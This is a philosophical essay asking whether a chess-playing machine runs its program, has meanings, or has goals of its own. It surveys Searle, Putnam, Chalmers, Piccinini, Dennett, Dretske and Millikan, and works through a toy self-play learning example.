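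They can find it without giving up the idea of real patterns, because the comparison of +1 with −6 is also a pattern, in the machine's circuits. Millhouse (2021) proposes a test based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system itself faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program can interpret it that way. For the chess machine, the program would need to specify which voltages count as a 1, which memory boxes stand for which squares, and little else. A program that read the same game into a list of random voltages would need to be about as long as the record of the game.

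## Is even the program in the machine, or is it read into it?

Many people who doubt that the chess machine wants anything would still say that it runs a program. Searle argues that the machine contains circuits and voltages, and that it runs a program only because people treat some of the voltages as symbols.

Searle made this argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* in 1990 and repeated it almost word for word in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. He wanted to refute the theory that the brain is a computer, but his argument starts with ordinary computers.

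### Looking for the 0s and 1s

Searle begins with Alan Turing's definition of a computing machine. Turing's machine can change a 0 on its tape to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, and it can move the tape one square to the left or right. A list of instructions determines which of these it does. A home computer has no actual 0s or 1s inside it, but it has things that people can treat as 0s and 1s, such as two levels of voltage. Many other things would work too, and Searle cites Block's example of a machine that uses cats, mice and cheese instead of electricity, and another writer's suggestion of trained pigeons.

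Writers who think the brain is a computer see no problem here, because carburettors can be made from different materials too. Searle replies that a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of, whereas a computer has to manipulate symbols, and being a symbol isn't a physical property like mass. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that asking whether something is a digital computer is more like asking whether it is a symbol than whether it is a pump. Biologists discovered that the heart is a pump, but according to Searle, nobody could discover a program in that way, because people assign programs to physical things.

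The first of his two conclusions was that anything complex enough can run any program. The wall behind him, he wrote, was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as WordStar. But he thought a stricter definition of computation could probably rule this out, for example by taking account of how the program's states cause one another.

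Searle's other conclusion is that programs are observer-relative, and he thought no stricter definition could change that. Suppose scientists found a pattern of events in his brain with exactly the structure of the text editor vi. They would have discovered the pattern, but Searle says that it would not be functioning as a computation unless someone interpreted it as one. He compares this to finding natural objects with the shape of chairs, which do not function as chairs until somebody regards them or uses them that way. (In his earlier argument about the Chinese room, he had accepted that computers have symbols and denied only that having them is enough for understanding.)

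So even if the wall does not run WordStar, Searle would still deny that the chess machine runs its program all by itself.

### How to find a program in a wall

Searle did not explain how to match the wall's molecules to WordStar. Putnam had published a method in 1988 for simpler programs, which take no input and consist of states and a rule for which state comes next. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes and criticizes his method.

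We can divide a wall's history from 12:00 to 12:06 into six one-minute stages. Outside radiation and gravity keep changing the wall slightly, so Putnam assumes that it is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can call all the states it passes through in the first minute s1, those in the second s2, and so on up to s6. We can then define state A as s1, s3 or s5, and state B as s2, s4 or s6 (these are unrelated to the chess moves A and B). Under these definitions, the wall has gone through ABABAB, just as it would if it were running a program with the rules "after A, go to B" and "after B, go to A".

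The same six stages will do for other programs, including a summary of the chess machine's decision:

| Stage of the wall | Two-state program | Three-state program | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | P | considers taking the knight |
| s2 | B | Q | stores −6 |
| s3 | A | R | considers taking the pawn |
| s4 | B | P | stores +1 |
| s5 | A | Q | compares the scores |
| s6 | B | R | takes the pawn |

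We can label six stages of the wall with As and Bs in 2^6 = 64 ways, so we can match the wall to any six-letter sequence of As and Bs. We therefore learn nothing about the wall from the claim that it "went through ABABAB".

The philosopher Jack Copeland objects that these labels are assigned after the fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, he holds that a genuine description of a computer fixes what its physical states stand for before the machine does the computing. Anyone who wanted the wall to choose a chess move would have to work out the move first and then write it in the last row of the table. The biologist John Maynard Smith made a related point in his reply to Searle's letter, where he wrote that people can simulate digestion on a computer but can't use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane.

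### What the wall would have done

Chalmers's main objection is that a program also covers cases that never come up. If a system runs the two-state program, it must go to B *whenever* it is in A, however it got there. The wall doesn't meet this condition, because a draught at 12:01 might have put it into a state that isn't in s2 or any other stage.

A program can also have states that a particular run never reaches. Suppose we add two states, C and D, with the rules "after C, go to D" and "after D, go to C". A run that starts in A never reaches C, but a machine that runs this program must be able to enter C, and if it did, it would have to go to D next. Putnam's labels don't determine which states of the wall count as C.

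Chalmers then shows how to get round both of these problems. Take an object that contains a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it, and label its states like this:

| Clock reading | Dial set to 1 | Dial set to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | A | C |
| 4 | B | D |

Chalmers proves that an object with a clock and a dial can run every program that takes no input. For example, if the dial is at 1, the object alternates between states A and B, but it would have alternated between C and D if someone had set the dial to 2. Chalmers takes this result to show that programs without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, since each starting state determines every later state.

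A chess program takes inputs. It has to go into different states depending on whether the opponent protects the pawn or moves her king, while the clock ticks on regardless of what she does. Putnam accepted that inputs and outputs restrict the choice of labels, and claimed only that a system giving the right output for every input runs *every* program that would give those outputs.

Chalmers imagines one program that always prints 0, and another that works out whether a number is prime and then prints 0 whatever the answer is. They have the same outputs, but only the second seems to test for primes. Yet if a machine running the first program also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, someone can label each possible record with the state the second program would have reached, and the machine might then count as running the second program too. In the same way, a machine that looks up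 its chess moves in an enormous list might count as running Shannon's program, although it never compares two scores.

### A state with parts

Chalmers thinks the trouble comes from treating a machine's whole state as a single unit, such as A or B. The state of Shannon's program has parts, including the 64 numbers for the board, the piece values and the scores. He proposes describing programs as *combinatorial-state automata*, in which a state is a list of components and a rule gives each component's next value. A physical system runs such a program only if each component has its own region in the system and the regions affect one another as the rules require for every combination of values.

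This condition is very demanding because the rules have to hold for every possible board, including boards that could never occur in a game. Each of the 64 numbers for the board has 13 possible values, one for each kind of white or black piece and one for an empty square, so there are 13^64 possible boards, or about 2 × 10^71.

The chess machine is built to meet the condition. For instance, lowering the queen's value raises the score for taking the knight. Someone could call one patch of the wall "the queen's value" and another "the score for taking the knight", but there is no reason to expect that altering the first would change the second in the right way. The lookup machine also fails the condition, because it has no separate part for the queen's value.

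Chalmers admits that the condition isn't perfect. It would still let in a system in which every part kept a record of what all the other parts had been doing. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as long after a hundred steps, so nobody will ever build one that runs for long. Chalmers still thinks such a system should not count, but he leaves open exactly what further condition would exclude it. The condition may also exclude some real computers, because they move a number from one memory location to another as space becomes free. He suggests handling these in two stages, first describing the program that keeps track of the locations and then showing how the chess program relates to it.

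Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies to Chalmers with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on a particular run. But a recording of a chess game also goes through the right moves in the right order. People who say a machine runs a chess program usually expect it to answer a move nobody has played yet, and a sequence of states from one game does not show that it can.

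Chalmers concludes that Searle's wall almost certainly doesn't run WordStar. He grants that programs are observer-relative in a weak sense, because one machine usually runs several programs and people can choose which to talk about. But their choice doesn't affect whether the machine runs a particular program.

### Does someone have to choose the symbols?

Searle could accept all of this and still say that nothing in the chess machine is a number until somebody treats it as one. To see what he might mean, suppose a single circuit's output voltage is high only when both its input voltages are high.

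| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the circuit is an AND gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it is an OR gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit makes one reading correct and the other wrong.

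But the choice is limited. However someone labels the three wires, the output in one row of the truth table will differ from the output in the other three. This circuit therefore can't be a gate that gives 1 when *exactly* one input is 1, because that gate gives 1 in two rows and 0 in two. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, notes that Searle himself later said that people can't use just any circuit as an AND gate.

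Preston thinks Searle was right about something important but described it badly. According to Preston, the chess machine computes whether or not anyone is observing it, and regardless of what people now think about it. Whether it computes depends instead on somebody having assigned 0 and 1 to its voltages at some point. He compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency is an objective fact, but it depends on what a central bank did in the past. So computers literally compute, though physicists couldn't discover this about them.

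Preston's view fits the names of the gates better than what the gates do. Suppose two engineers write manuals for the same chess machine, and one treats high voltage as 1 while the other treats it as 0. They will disagree about which gates are AND gates, but if neither makes a mistake, both will predict that the machine takes the pawn.

Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, finds three meanings of "intrinsic" in Searle's writing. Searle sometimes calls a feature intrinsic if lower-level physical properties determine it, sometimes if it can be defined in physical terms, and most often if it is real and not merely "as if". Physics doesn't define "cooling fan", yet cooling fans are real, so Searle's defender needs some further reason to conclude that a feature isn't real because it can't be defined in physical terms. Endicott also says that we should consider how parts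 are disposed to interact, and not just the state of the wall at one moment. He concludes that the main premises of Searle's arguments need more support.

White's *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* develops a useful comparison with DNA. In cells, groups of three bases stand for amino acids, the components of proteins. Nothing about a particular group required it to stand for its amino acid, yet cells made proteins this way long before there were biologists. So a code can be arbitrary without depending on an observer. Searle might reply that "stands for" is a human way of describing the chemistry. But the chemistry would still have a feature that makes this description work, as the chess machine's circuits do.

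Searle has a similar difficulty with explanations. He admits that people often explain what a computer did by saying that it was running vi rather than another editor. He says such explanations refer only to the hardware and the intentions of the people who programmed it, much as someone might explain how a novel begins by saying that it is *Anna Karenina*. But suppose a memory fault changes the queen's value from 9 to 1, and the machine gives up its queen. "The stored value dropped to 1" is still a good explanation, even though nobody intended the change.

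Searle's view may also imply that nothing computes, not even a personal computer. A Turing machine can be in only one state at a time. But anyone can swap the labels in Putnam's construction, so that s1 counts as B instead of A. If a possible label were enough to put the wall in a state, the wall would be in A and B simultaneously. It would then never change from one to the other, so it wouldn't run even the two-state program. The same reasoning would apply to a personal computer.

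The contradiction disappears if we say which labels we are using. "This circuit is an AND gate if high voltage means 1" can be true regardless of anyone's opinion. In the same way, someone on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track.

### Mechanisms and malfunctions

If a chip overheats and the chess machine treats −6 as greater than +1, then on Chalmers's account the machine is running a different program. An engineer would say it had made a mistake, and the *mechanistic account* that Piccinini defends in *Physical Computation* (2018) can explain why she would be right. On this account, a computer is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as the parts of a digestive system do. Its overall function is to process things such as strings of voltages according to a rule that depends only on differences between those things, so one could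 build the mechanism from other materials. A machine that breaks the rule has *miscomputed*.

The comparison circuit in the chess machine has the function of finding the larger number, so it can fail to do so. The wall can fail as a wall by collapsing, but it can't make a mistake in running WordStar, because its patches have no such functions. Requiring such functions excludes the wall more simply than Chalmers's condition does, but it raises the question of where a part's function comes from. If the comparison circuit has its function only because an engineer meant it to, then the mechanistic account's definition again depends on people.

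More recently, Piccinini and Neal Anderson have proposed a *robust mapping account* that relies on information instead. Its most important condition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, is that knowing a system's exact physical state must let you infer neither more nor less about the rest of the computation than knowing the computational state it stands for. Putnam's wall fails this condition because if you know only that it is in A, it could be in the first, third or fifth minute, but if you know that it is in s3, you can tell that exactly three labels remain. The chess machine passes as long as nothing breaks, because knowing the exact voltages that store the 9 doesn't help you predict its next move any better than knowing the 9.

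Kersten (2026), reviewing *The Physical Signature of Computation*, the book in which Anderson and Piccinini set out this account, explains how they grade descriptions of physical systems:

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Physical states and lawful changes match the program's | The clock with a dial |
| Robust | The physical states are also exactly as informative as the program's | A working chess computer on a space probe that nobody can reach |
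| Strong | Someone can also use the system to compute | A chess computer in a shop |

The space probe, which is not their example, shows that this scheme accommodates Searle's point about users without making everything depend on them. A machine's usefulness to people can raise its grade from robust to strong, but interpreting the wall cannot make it robust.

Philosophers have not settled on one of these accounts. Kersten calls the book a clear triumph, but asks whether it leaves the mechanistic account anything to explain, and how it fits the models that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists actually use. Chalmers accepts that every physical system runs at least some trivial program, but Anderson and Piccinini deny it. Physicists are also working on the question. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *What does it mean to compute?*, David Wolpert and Jan Korbel published a formal method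 in January 2026 for identifying what a natural system computes. They would treat a network of chemical reactions as a computer, with the starting concentrations as input and the final ones as output.

### A program that isn't about chess

These replies show that much of the chess program is in the machine. The machine has separate parts that can each be in several distinguishable states, and the parts affect one another as the program specifies. They would do so even in positions that never arise. All this would still be true if everyone forgot what the machine was for. People do, however, choose whether to call a high voltage 1 or 0, and which of the machine's programs to talk about.

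Searle's argument would therefore be hard to use against the machine's goals alone, because if it succeeds, the program isn't in the machine either. If Chalmers's reply succeeds, the machine really does compute a number for each move and make the move with the highest number, and a goal that consisted only of doing this would be as real as the program.

But running the program doesn't settle whether the stored 9 stands for a *queen*, because the circuits would treat it the same way whatever it stood for. They could be playing a naval war game with the rules of chess, in which an aircraft carrier moves like a queen, and they would still meet all of Chalmers's conditions.

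Piccinini accepts this consequence, since he argues that a system can compute without representing anything. Supporters of the *semantic account* hold that there is no computation without representation. On their view, the chess machine is a computer only if its states represent something, but supporters still need to explain what makes those states represent queens. On either view, showing that the program is in the machine would not show that the machine has any beliefs about chess.

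## Does a machine only borrow its purposes and meanings from its designer?

If the chess machine has beliefs about chess, something must connect its stored 9 with queens. People are the obvious source of that connection, and perhaps the only one. Shannon took the number from the values players give the pieces, a programmer types it in, and an opponent reads the machine's output as moves on a board.

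Someone who holds the most careful form of the description-only view can accept that the circuits compare +1 with −6, that the comparison leads to move B, and that all this would happen with nobody watching. She denies only that anything in the machine is about a queen, or aims at winning, independently of what people made the machine for and how they use it.

### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

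In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle uses thirst to distinguish three kinds of attribution. If someone has drunk nothing all day and is thirsty, her thirst is *intrinsic*, because she has it whatever anyone says about her. If she says that her lawn is thirsty, she means only that it needs water, not that the grass wants anything. Searle calls this *as-if* intentionality and does not count it as a kind of intentionality at all. The French sentence "J'ai soif" does mean "I am thirsty", but its intentionality is *derived*, because it has that meaning only through French speakers' use of it.

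On this scheme, the machine's symbols and its wants fall under different headings:

| Kind | Searle's example | In the chess game |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | A person's thirst | The opponent's wish to keep her own queen |
| Derived | The French sentence | The stored 9, which a programmer uses for a queen's value |
| As-if | The thirsty lawn | The machine's "wanting" to keep its queen |

Searle argues that a machine doing long division does not even follow rules, because its designers have only made it behave as if it did. A person doing the same division consciously follows the steps, and this explains what she writes down.

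The philosopher John Haugeland drew a similar distinction between original and derived intentionality. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrates it with an encyclopaedia, which contains information only as a device that people designed and use. If someone puts the encyclopaedia into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think she is talking to a person, but the computer is still a tool. A chess computer has more independent goals, such as defeating its opponent and perhaps hiding what it "knows" from that opponent. Yet it is easy to feel that it is still only a tool or a toy, and that its states are about the board only in the way that an encyclopaedia's contents are about their subjects. Dennett says that this line of thought has persuaded many people, although it is not really an argument.

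### Following the rules without knowing the game

In his Chinese room argument of 1980, Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes out the characters it specifies. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. The man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, so Searle concludes that running the program can't be enough for understanding. He sums this up by saying that syntax, the arrangement of symbols, is not sufficient for semantics, their meaning.

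One could set up a chess room by giving someone Shannon's program as a list of rules for changing 64 numbers. She would produce good moves without knowing that they were moves.

In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) describes being in nearly this position. The first time he had to teach a class to use a spreadsheet, he had never used one. An assistant told him to put a number in each of two cells and a formula in a third, and he did so with no idea that he was adding. He leaves open whether he was. If he was, the woman in the chess room may also be playing chess without knowing it. But other people had set up the spreadsheet for adding.

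A common reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. Other critics propose connecting the program to cameras and motors, so that its symbols have causal links with the things they stand for. Searle answers that the cameras would only bring in more symbols.

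His second answer is less convincing than his first. The argument shows at most that a program *by itself* does not determine what its symbols are about. A camera's signals arrive as voltages, but in a sense so do the signals from a person's eyes, and something connects those with the world. The thought experiment doesn't rule out that a machine's surroundings or its past could also connect its symbols with the world.

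### What physics leaves open

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that even a complete physical description of a machine would not reveal what it is for. In *Life's Irreducible Structure* (Polanyi, 1968), he argues that two principles control every machine. The laws of physics and chemistry govern its materials, and its design restricts those materials so that they serve a purpose. He calls such restrictions *boundary conditions*.

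His example of a boundary condition is the slope down which Galileo rolled balls. The laws of mechanics determine how a ball rolls at any given angle, but Galileo chose the angle. Similarly, the laws of electricity don't determine that a chess machine stores 9 as the value of a queen. If the machine breaks down, its materials still obey the same laws, but without the restrictions the design imposed.

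Polanyi also uses the example of chess, where the rules leave many moves open and a player's strategy narrows them down. The strategy is a boundary on the moves, and it is what interests people watching a game, whereas people boiling soup in a saucepan are interested in the soup, not the pan that confines it. He adds that people can sometimes turn one sort of boundary into the other by shifting their attention.

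This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the purpose is missing from the machine. Stapp's list of local values would include Galileo's angle and the stored 9, because it covers the arrangement of the parts as well as the laws. Polanyi's answer is that nobody could tell the purpose from such a list, because a machine's layout is meaningless until we guess how it works and what it is for. But such a guess can be right or wrong. An engineer who found the chess machine in a desert could discover from its circuits that it searches two moves deep and compares the results, even if she had never heard of chess.

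Polanyi also does not separate machines from living things in the way the description-only view requires. He says an organ is as puzzling as a machine part until physiologists discover how it benefits the animal. He also compares DNA to a printed page. The chemical forces in DNA do not determine the order of its bases, just as the chemistry of ink does not determine the order of the words, so the order can carry information. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that the order of the bases arose through chance variation and natural selection. A purpose can therefore go beyond the laws of physics, in his sense, even if no person imposed it.

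### Chess or the Six-Day War?

A case from Jerry Fodor's 1978 paper on computers and meaning further challenges the machine's connection with chess. Rapaport reports that Fodor, following a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined one computer simulating the Six-Day War of 1967 and another playing, or simulating, a game of chess. The programs happen to take both machines through identical internal states at every step.

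Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes Fodor's paper as an attack on artificial intelligence in general and on *procedural semantics* in particular. Procedural semantics is roughly the view that a symbol's meaning consists in the operations a program carries out with it. If a program about a war and a program about a chess game use the same operations, those operations can't be what makes one about tanks and the other about bishops.

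Milder versions of this happen in practice. Rapaport mentions a method for analysing X-ray data that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. He takes another example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who considers a program for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. Suppose that a machine receives the numerals 115 and 20 and prints 5. Whether it has made a mistake depends on how its users write numbers:

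| How users read the numerals | Numbers they stand for | Largest common divisor | Is the printed 5 correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ten | 115 and 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Base thirteen | 187 and 26 | 1 | No |

In base thirteen, 115 stands for 1 × 169 + 1 × 13 + 5. The voltages and steps are the same in both rows.

In Fodor's case, everyone can agree on which computation the machine performs and still ask what it is about. This differs from the case of a circuit that is an AND gate on one labelling and an OR gate on another, where the computation itself is in question. Shagrir discusses an argument from such cases, in which one physical system runs several abstract machines at once, to the conclusion that meaning helps determine which computation the system performs.

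Someone who looks beyond the program can tell the two readings apart. If the machine has a camera pointed at a chessboard and an arm to move the pieces, taking the queen off the board will change one of the 64 numbers, but moving a tank in the Sinai desert will not. Fodor himself thought causal links could give *mental* symbols their meaning, provided the theory allowed for mistakes. Suppose a man sees a cow in poor light and thinks "horse". Fodor proposed that cows can cause this thought only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if cows never did, so the thought means "horse".

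One could say the same of the machine. Perhaps it sometimes classifies a tall bishop as a queen, and does so only because its makers tuned it to respond to queens. But Fodor didn't think artefacts had original intentionality. When Dennett suggested that a group of philosophers begin with the simple case of a vending machine accepting a fake coin, Fodor called the case irrelevant because he thought Searle was right about artefacts.

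### A coin detector moves to Panama

Dennett went on to build his argument around that vending machine's coin detector, which he calls a *two-bitser*, after the American slang for a quarter. A US quarter puts the detector into a state, Q, that makes the machine accept the coin. Certain metal slugs also put it into Q. People call this a mistake only because the detector's makers and owners want it to detect quarters. Nothing in its physics makes it a quarter detector rather than a quarter-or-slug detector.

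Now suppose that its owners send it to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 came from American mints, which struck them from the same metal stock as quarters, so vending machines couldn't tell the two apart. The detector works exactly as before, but what counts as a mistake has changed:

| Object inserted | What the detector does | In the United States | In Panama |
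|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Mistake |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Mistake | Correct |
| Metal slug | Accepts it | Mistake | Mistake |

Dennett holds that when the change happens depends on how the detector got its new job. If the owner of a Panamanian soft-drink franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, even its first acceptance there is a correct detection of one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody begins to rely on it.

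Even if a machine borrows its meanings, it need not borrow them from its designer. The detector could have "Model A Two-Bitser" stamped on its case and still count as mistaken when it accepted a quarter in Panama. Dennett also imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless watch that is an excellent paperweight. He thinks looking at what such a thing does well is usually a better way to work out what it is for than asking its maker.

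Fodor and Searle could accept all this, since they regard talk about what a coin detector means as a convenient metaphor. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people.

### The robot and the genes

Dennett asks you to imagine that you want to live to see 2401, and that the only way is to hibernate in a capsule. You can't count on your descendants to look after it, so you build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Because you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans. It may have to compete or ally with other people's robots, and it may take up projects that last a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

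If artefacts have only derived intentionality, then so does a robot built to protect something else, however clever it becomes. Dennett argues that if being built to protect something else makes the robot's purposes derived, then human purposes are derived too. He draws on Richard Dawkins's description of people and other organisms as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve genes. Dennett also says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

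A robot's designer has thoughts about what the robot is for, whereas natural selection has no thoughts at all. A French sentence borrows its meaning from speakers who already mean something, but people can't borrow meaning from natural selection in that way, because it doesn't mean anything. Dennett accepts that selection represents nothing and has no foresight, but he replies that a feature can still exist for a reason. Hearts, for example, exist because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make. *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* takes the phrase in its title from a nineteenth-century critic who was appalled by the idea that something could make a perfect machine without knowing how. Dennett thinks this is exactly what Darwin discovered, and that Turing similarly discovered that a machine can do arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is.

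Searle and Dennett therefore use "derived" differently. For Searle, a derived meaning comes from somebody who already has meanings, and the comparison with genes doesn't show that human meanings are derived in this sense. Dennett uses the word more broadly, for a meaning that comes from whatever process shaped the thing that has it. Human meanings may well be derived in Dennett's sense, but that is no reason to call them unreal.

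Searle can also reply that people's thoughts are intrinsic whether or not anything designed them. He thinks that brains produce thoughts through their biology, and that running a program does not do the same. Dennett's story about the genes does not refute that claim, but Searle would need to defend it on other grounds.

Dennett also concludes that when two accounts of what a state is for are equally well supported, there is no further fact about which is right, for people as much as for coin detectors. Many philosophers find this harder to accept. Suppose someone secretly moves a man, Jones, to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. Jones sees one and thinks what he would have thought on seeing a horse. Fodor and others hold that he must be having either a false thought about a horse or a true one about a schmorse. Dennett thinks there may be no fact that settles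 which.

### Meanings that explain what a state does

Fred Dretske looked for a kind of meaning that didn't depend on anybody's purposes. He began with what he called natural meaning. When a doorbell is working, its ringing means that someone is pressing the button. If a short circuit makes it ring, the ringing doesn't mean this, whatever the manufacturer intended. Natural meaning therefore doesn't depend on interpreters, but unlike a belief, it can't be false.

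Dretske added functions to his account to allow for errors. A state misrepresents when it fails to indicate what it has the function of indicating. A doorbell gets its function from the people who installed it, so he needed functions that don't come from people. He also required a state's meaning to help explain what the state does. A soprano's high note may shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't explain why the glass breaks.

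His solution was learning. Suppose that something in an animal's brain becomes active when a certain kind of berry is nearby. The animal eats the berries and benefits, and learning strengthens the link between that activity and eating. The activity later causes the animal to eat because it indicated berries in the past. The hand-coded 9, by contrast, has its effect because the programmer's own beliefs about queens led her to give it that role in the program.

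In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske wrote that people could in principle make an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was first made.

Fodor objected that this theory needs a sharp line between the learning period, when the state acquires its meaning, and the period afterwards, when it can be wrong. He questioned whether anything marks the end of learning. The line does seem arbitrary for an animal, but not for many trained programs, because engineers stop the training at a known moment and then use the program without changing its parameters.

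Fodor also objected that Dretske's theory leaves out anything innate. Dretske accepted this and denied that there are innate beliefs. Dennett gives the example of a newly hatched cuckoo, which pushes the other eggs out of the nest without having learned to. He asks why trial and error over many generations can't give a state its function if trial and error during an animal's life can.

### Content from a history of selection

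Ruth Millikan's theory bases a thing's *proper function* on selection over generations. The function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why more of them came to exist. Hearts make noise as well as pump blood, but pumping is their function because it helped earlier animals survive. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, so the theory allows for failure.

Millikan explains content in the same way. A frog snaps at small dark things that move, including lead pellets that an experimenter tosses at it. On her account, the signal from the frog's eye means that food is there, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it got them food. A pellet therefore makes the signal false. Someone who took the signal to mean only "small dark moving thing" could say that the frog had made no mistake.

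This method may still give imprecise answers. Many animals have nerve cells that respond to shapes with left-right symmetry. Dennett reports Valentino Braitenberg's explanation that, before there were buildings, almost the only things with this symmetry were other animals facing the viewer. The cells' signal might then mean "someone is looking at you", or "predator", or "predator, rival or mate". Dennett doesn't think the history of selection picks out one of these as the correct translation.

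Millikan's theory also covers artefacts. A tool can get its function from its maker's intentions, and she treats that function as fully real. It can also have a selection history of its own, if people copy it because it worked. Parts of a hand-written chess program can have such a history too. The developers of Stockfish test a proposed change over thousands of games and keep it only if the program plays well enough, so a number in the code that survives this testing is there partly because of what it did in those games.

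### Three chess machines

The theories give different verdicts on three machines that might all refuse to give up a queen for a knight.

The first is Shannon's chess program, in which somebody typed in the queen's value of 9. The second learned by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in 2017. The third is a physical duplicate of the second that formed by accident. Donald Davidson proposed the human version in 1987, imagining that lightning struck a swamp and produced an exact copy of him, known as Swampman.

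A toy version of the second machine shows what is different about it. Let q be the number of queens the program has, minus the number its opponent has. The program predicts the result of the game as v = w × q, where w starts at 0. The result, z, is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After each game, the program replaces w with

w + 0.1 × (z − v) × q.

| Game | q | Prediction v | Result z | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
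| 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.10 | −1 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1 | 0.19 | −1 | 0.07 |

If the side with the extra queen wins nine games in ten and loses the other, w will end up hovering around 0.8. If the rules of the game made queens a handicap, w would become negative. Nobody tells the program what a queen is worth, and w has the value it does because of what queens did in earlier games. (AlphaZero adjusted a large neural network instead of a single number, and also learned which moves to consider.)

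None of these philosophers worked through this particular set of machines, but their accounts seem to have the following consequences:

| Account | Hand-coded program | Self-taught program | Accidental duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Derived content | Derived content | As-if only, until people use it |
| Dretske | Content that people assigned | Perhaps content of its own | None at first |
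| Millikan | Content from its makers, and from any selection | Content from selection during training | None |
| Dennett | Whatever the best interpretation gives it | The same | Unclear |

Searle sees no important difference between the first two machines, because training only rearranges symbols that have no meaning of their own. Dretske thinks the difference is decisive. In the self-taught program, the connection between w and queens explains why w now affects the moves as it does, and the explanation doesn't involve any programmer's belief about the value of a queen.

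Fodor's puzzle also has a better answer in the case of the self-taught program. Someone can still read the program's states as a record of the Six-Day War. But w would have been different if queens moved differently, and a change in the course of the war would not have affected it, so the program's history links it to the game. That history does not link it to carved wooden queens, since its training involved none. It also does not rule out a naval game with exactly the same rules, although one could reasonably call that chess under another name.

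The duplicate is the hardest case for theories based on history. It has the same circuits as the self-taught machine, it will play the same moves, and an engineer who changed its numbers would see the same results. Millikan accepts that an accidental copy of a person would at first have no beliefs, because a belief needs the right kind of past. Some other properties also depend on the past. Davidson pointed out that a burn may look exactly like sunburn, but it isn't sunburn unless the sun caused it.

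Still, an opponent could predict the duplicate just as well by assuming that it wanted to win. In *True Believers*, Dennett treated that kind of predictive success as enough for having beliefs and desires. By the rule he applied to the coin detector that reached Panama by accident, the duplicate's first move would mean nothing. But his remark about reading a thing's function from what it does well is closer to his earlier view, so the table lists his verdict as open.

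The example also shows that "meaning of its own" can refer to either original or intrinsic content. If Millikan is right, the self-taught program's content is original because it doesn't come from anyone else's thoughts about queens. But it isn't intrinsic in Stapp's sense, because a complete list of the machine's present physical values would also describe the duplicate. In *Computers Aren't Syntax All the Way Down or Content All the Way Up*, Bozşahin (2018) calls a physical state together with its causal history *broad content*, and the current state alone *narrow content*. In these terms, the duplicate has the same narrow content as the original machine but lacks its broad content.

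### Can training give a machine a goal of its own?

Even if the self-taught program has acquired its own estimate of what a queen is worth, people made winning its goal when they wrote the rule that counts a win as +1 and a loss as -1. If they had swapped the signs, the same training would have produced a program that tried to lose. That is a good reason to say the goal came from people, but a goal can belong to someone who got it from somebody else. For example, a girl whose parents brought her up to love chess may really love it.

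In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) treated a product as artificial intelligence if people designed and specified it in terms of a computational structure. A self-taught program fits this description only partly, because people specify its network and learning rule but not the numbers it learns.

Bozşahin is more cautious about what learning changes. He argues that today's computers support learning but that nobody has designed them to learn. He also thinks that a successful computer model of the mind would explain the mind without giving the computer one. In self-play, the computer's basic instructions stay the same and only stored numbers change. But a brain's basic chemistry also stays much the same while its connections change, so fixed instructions alone don't seem to show that the content belongs to somebody else.

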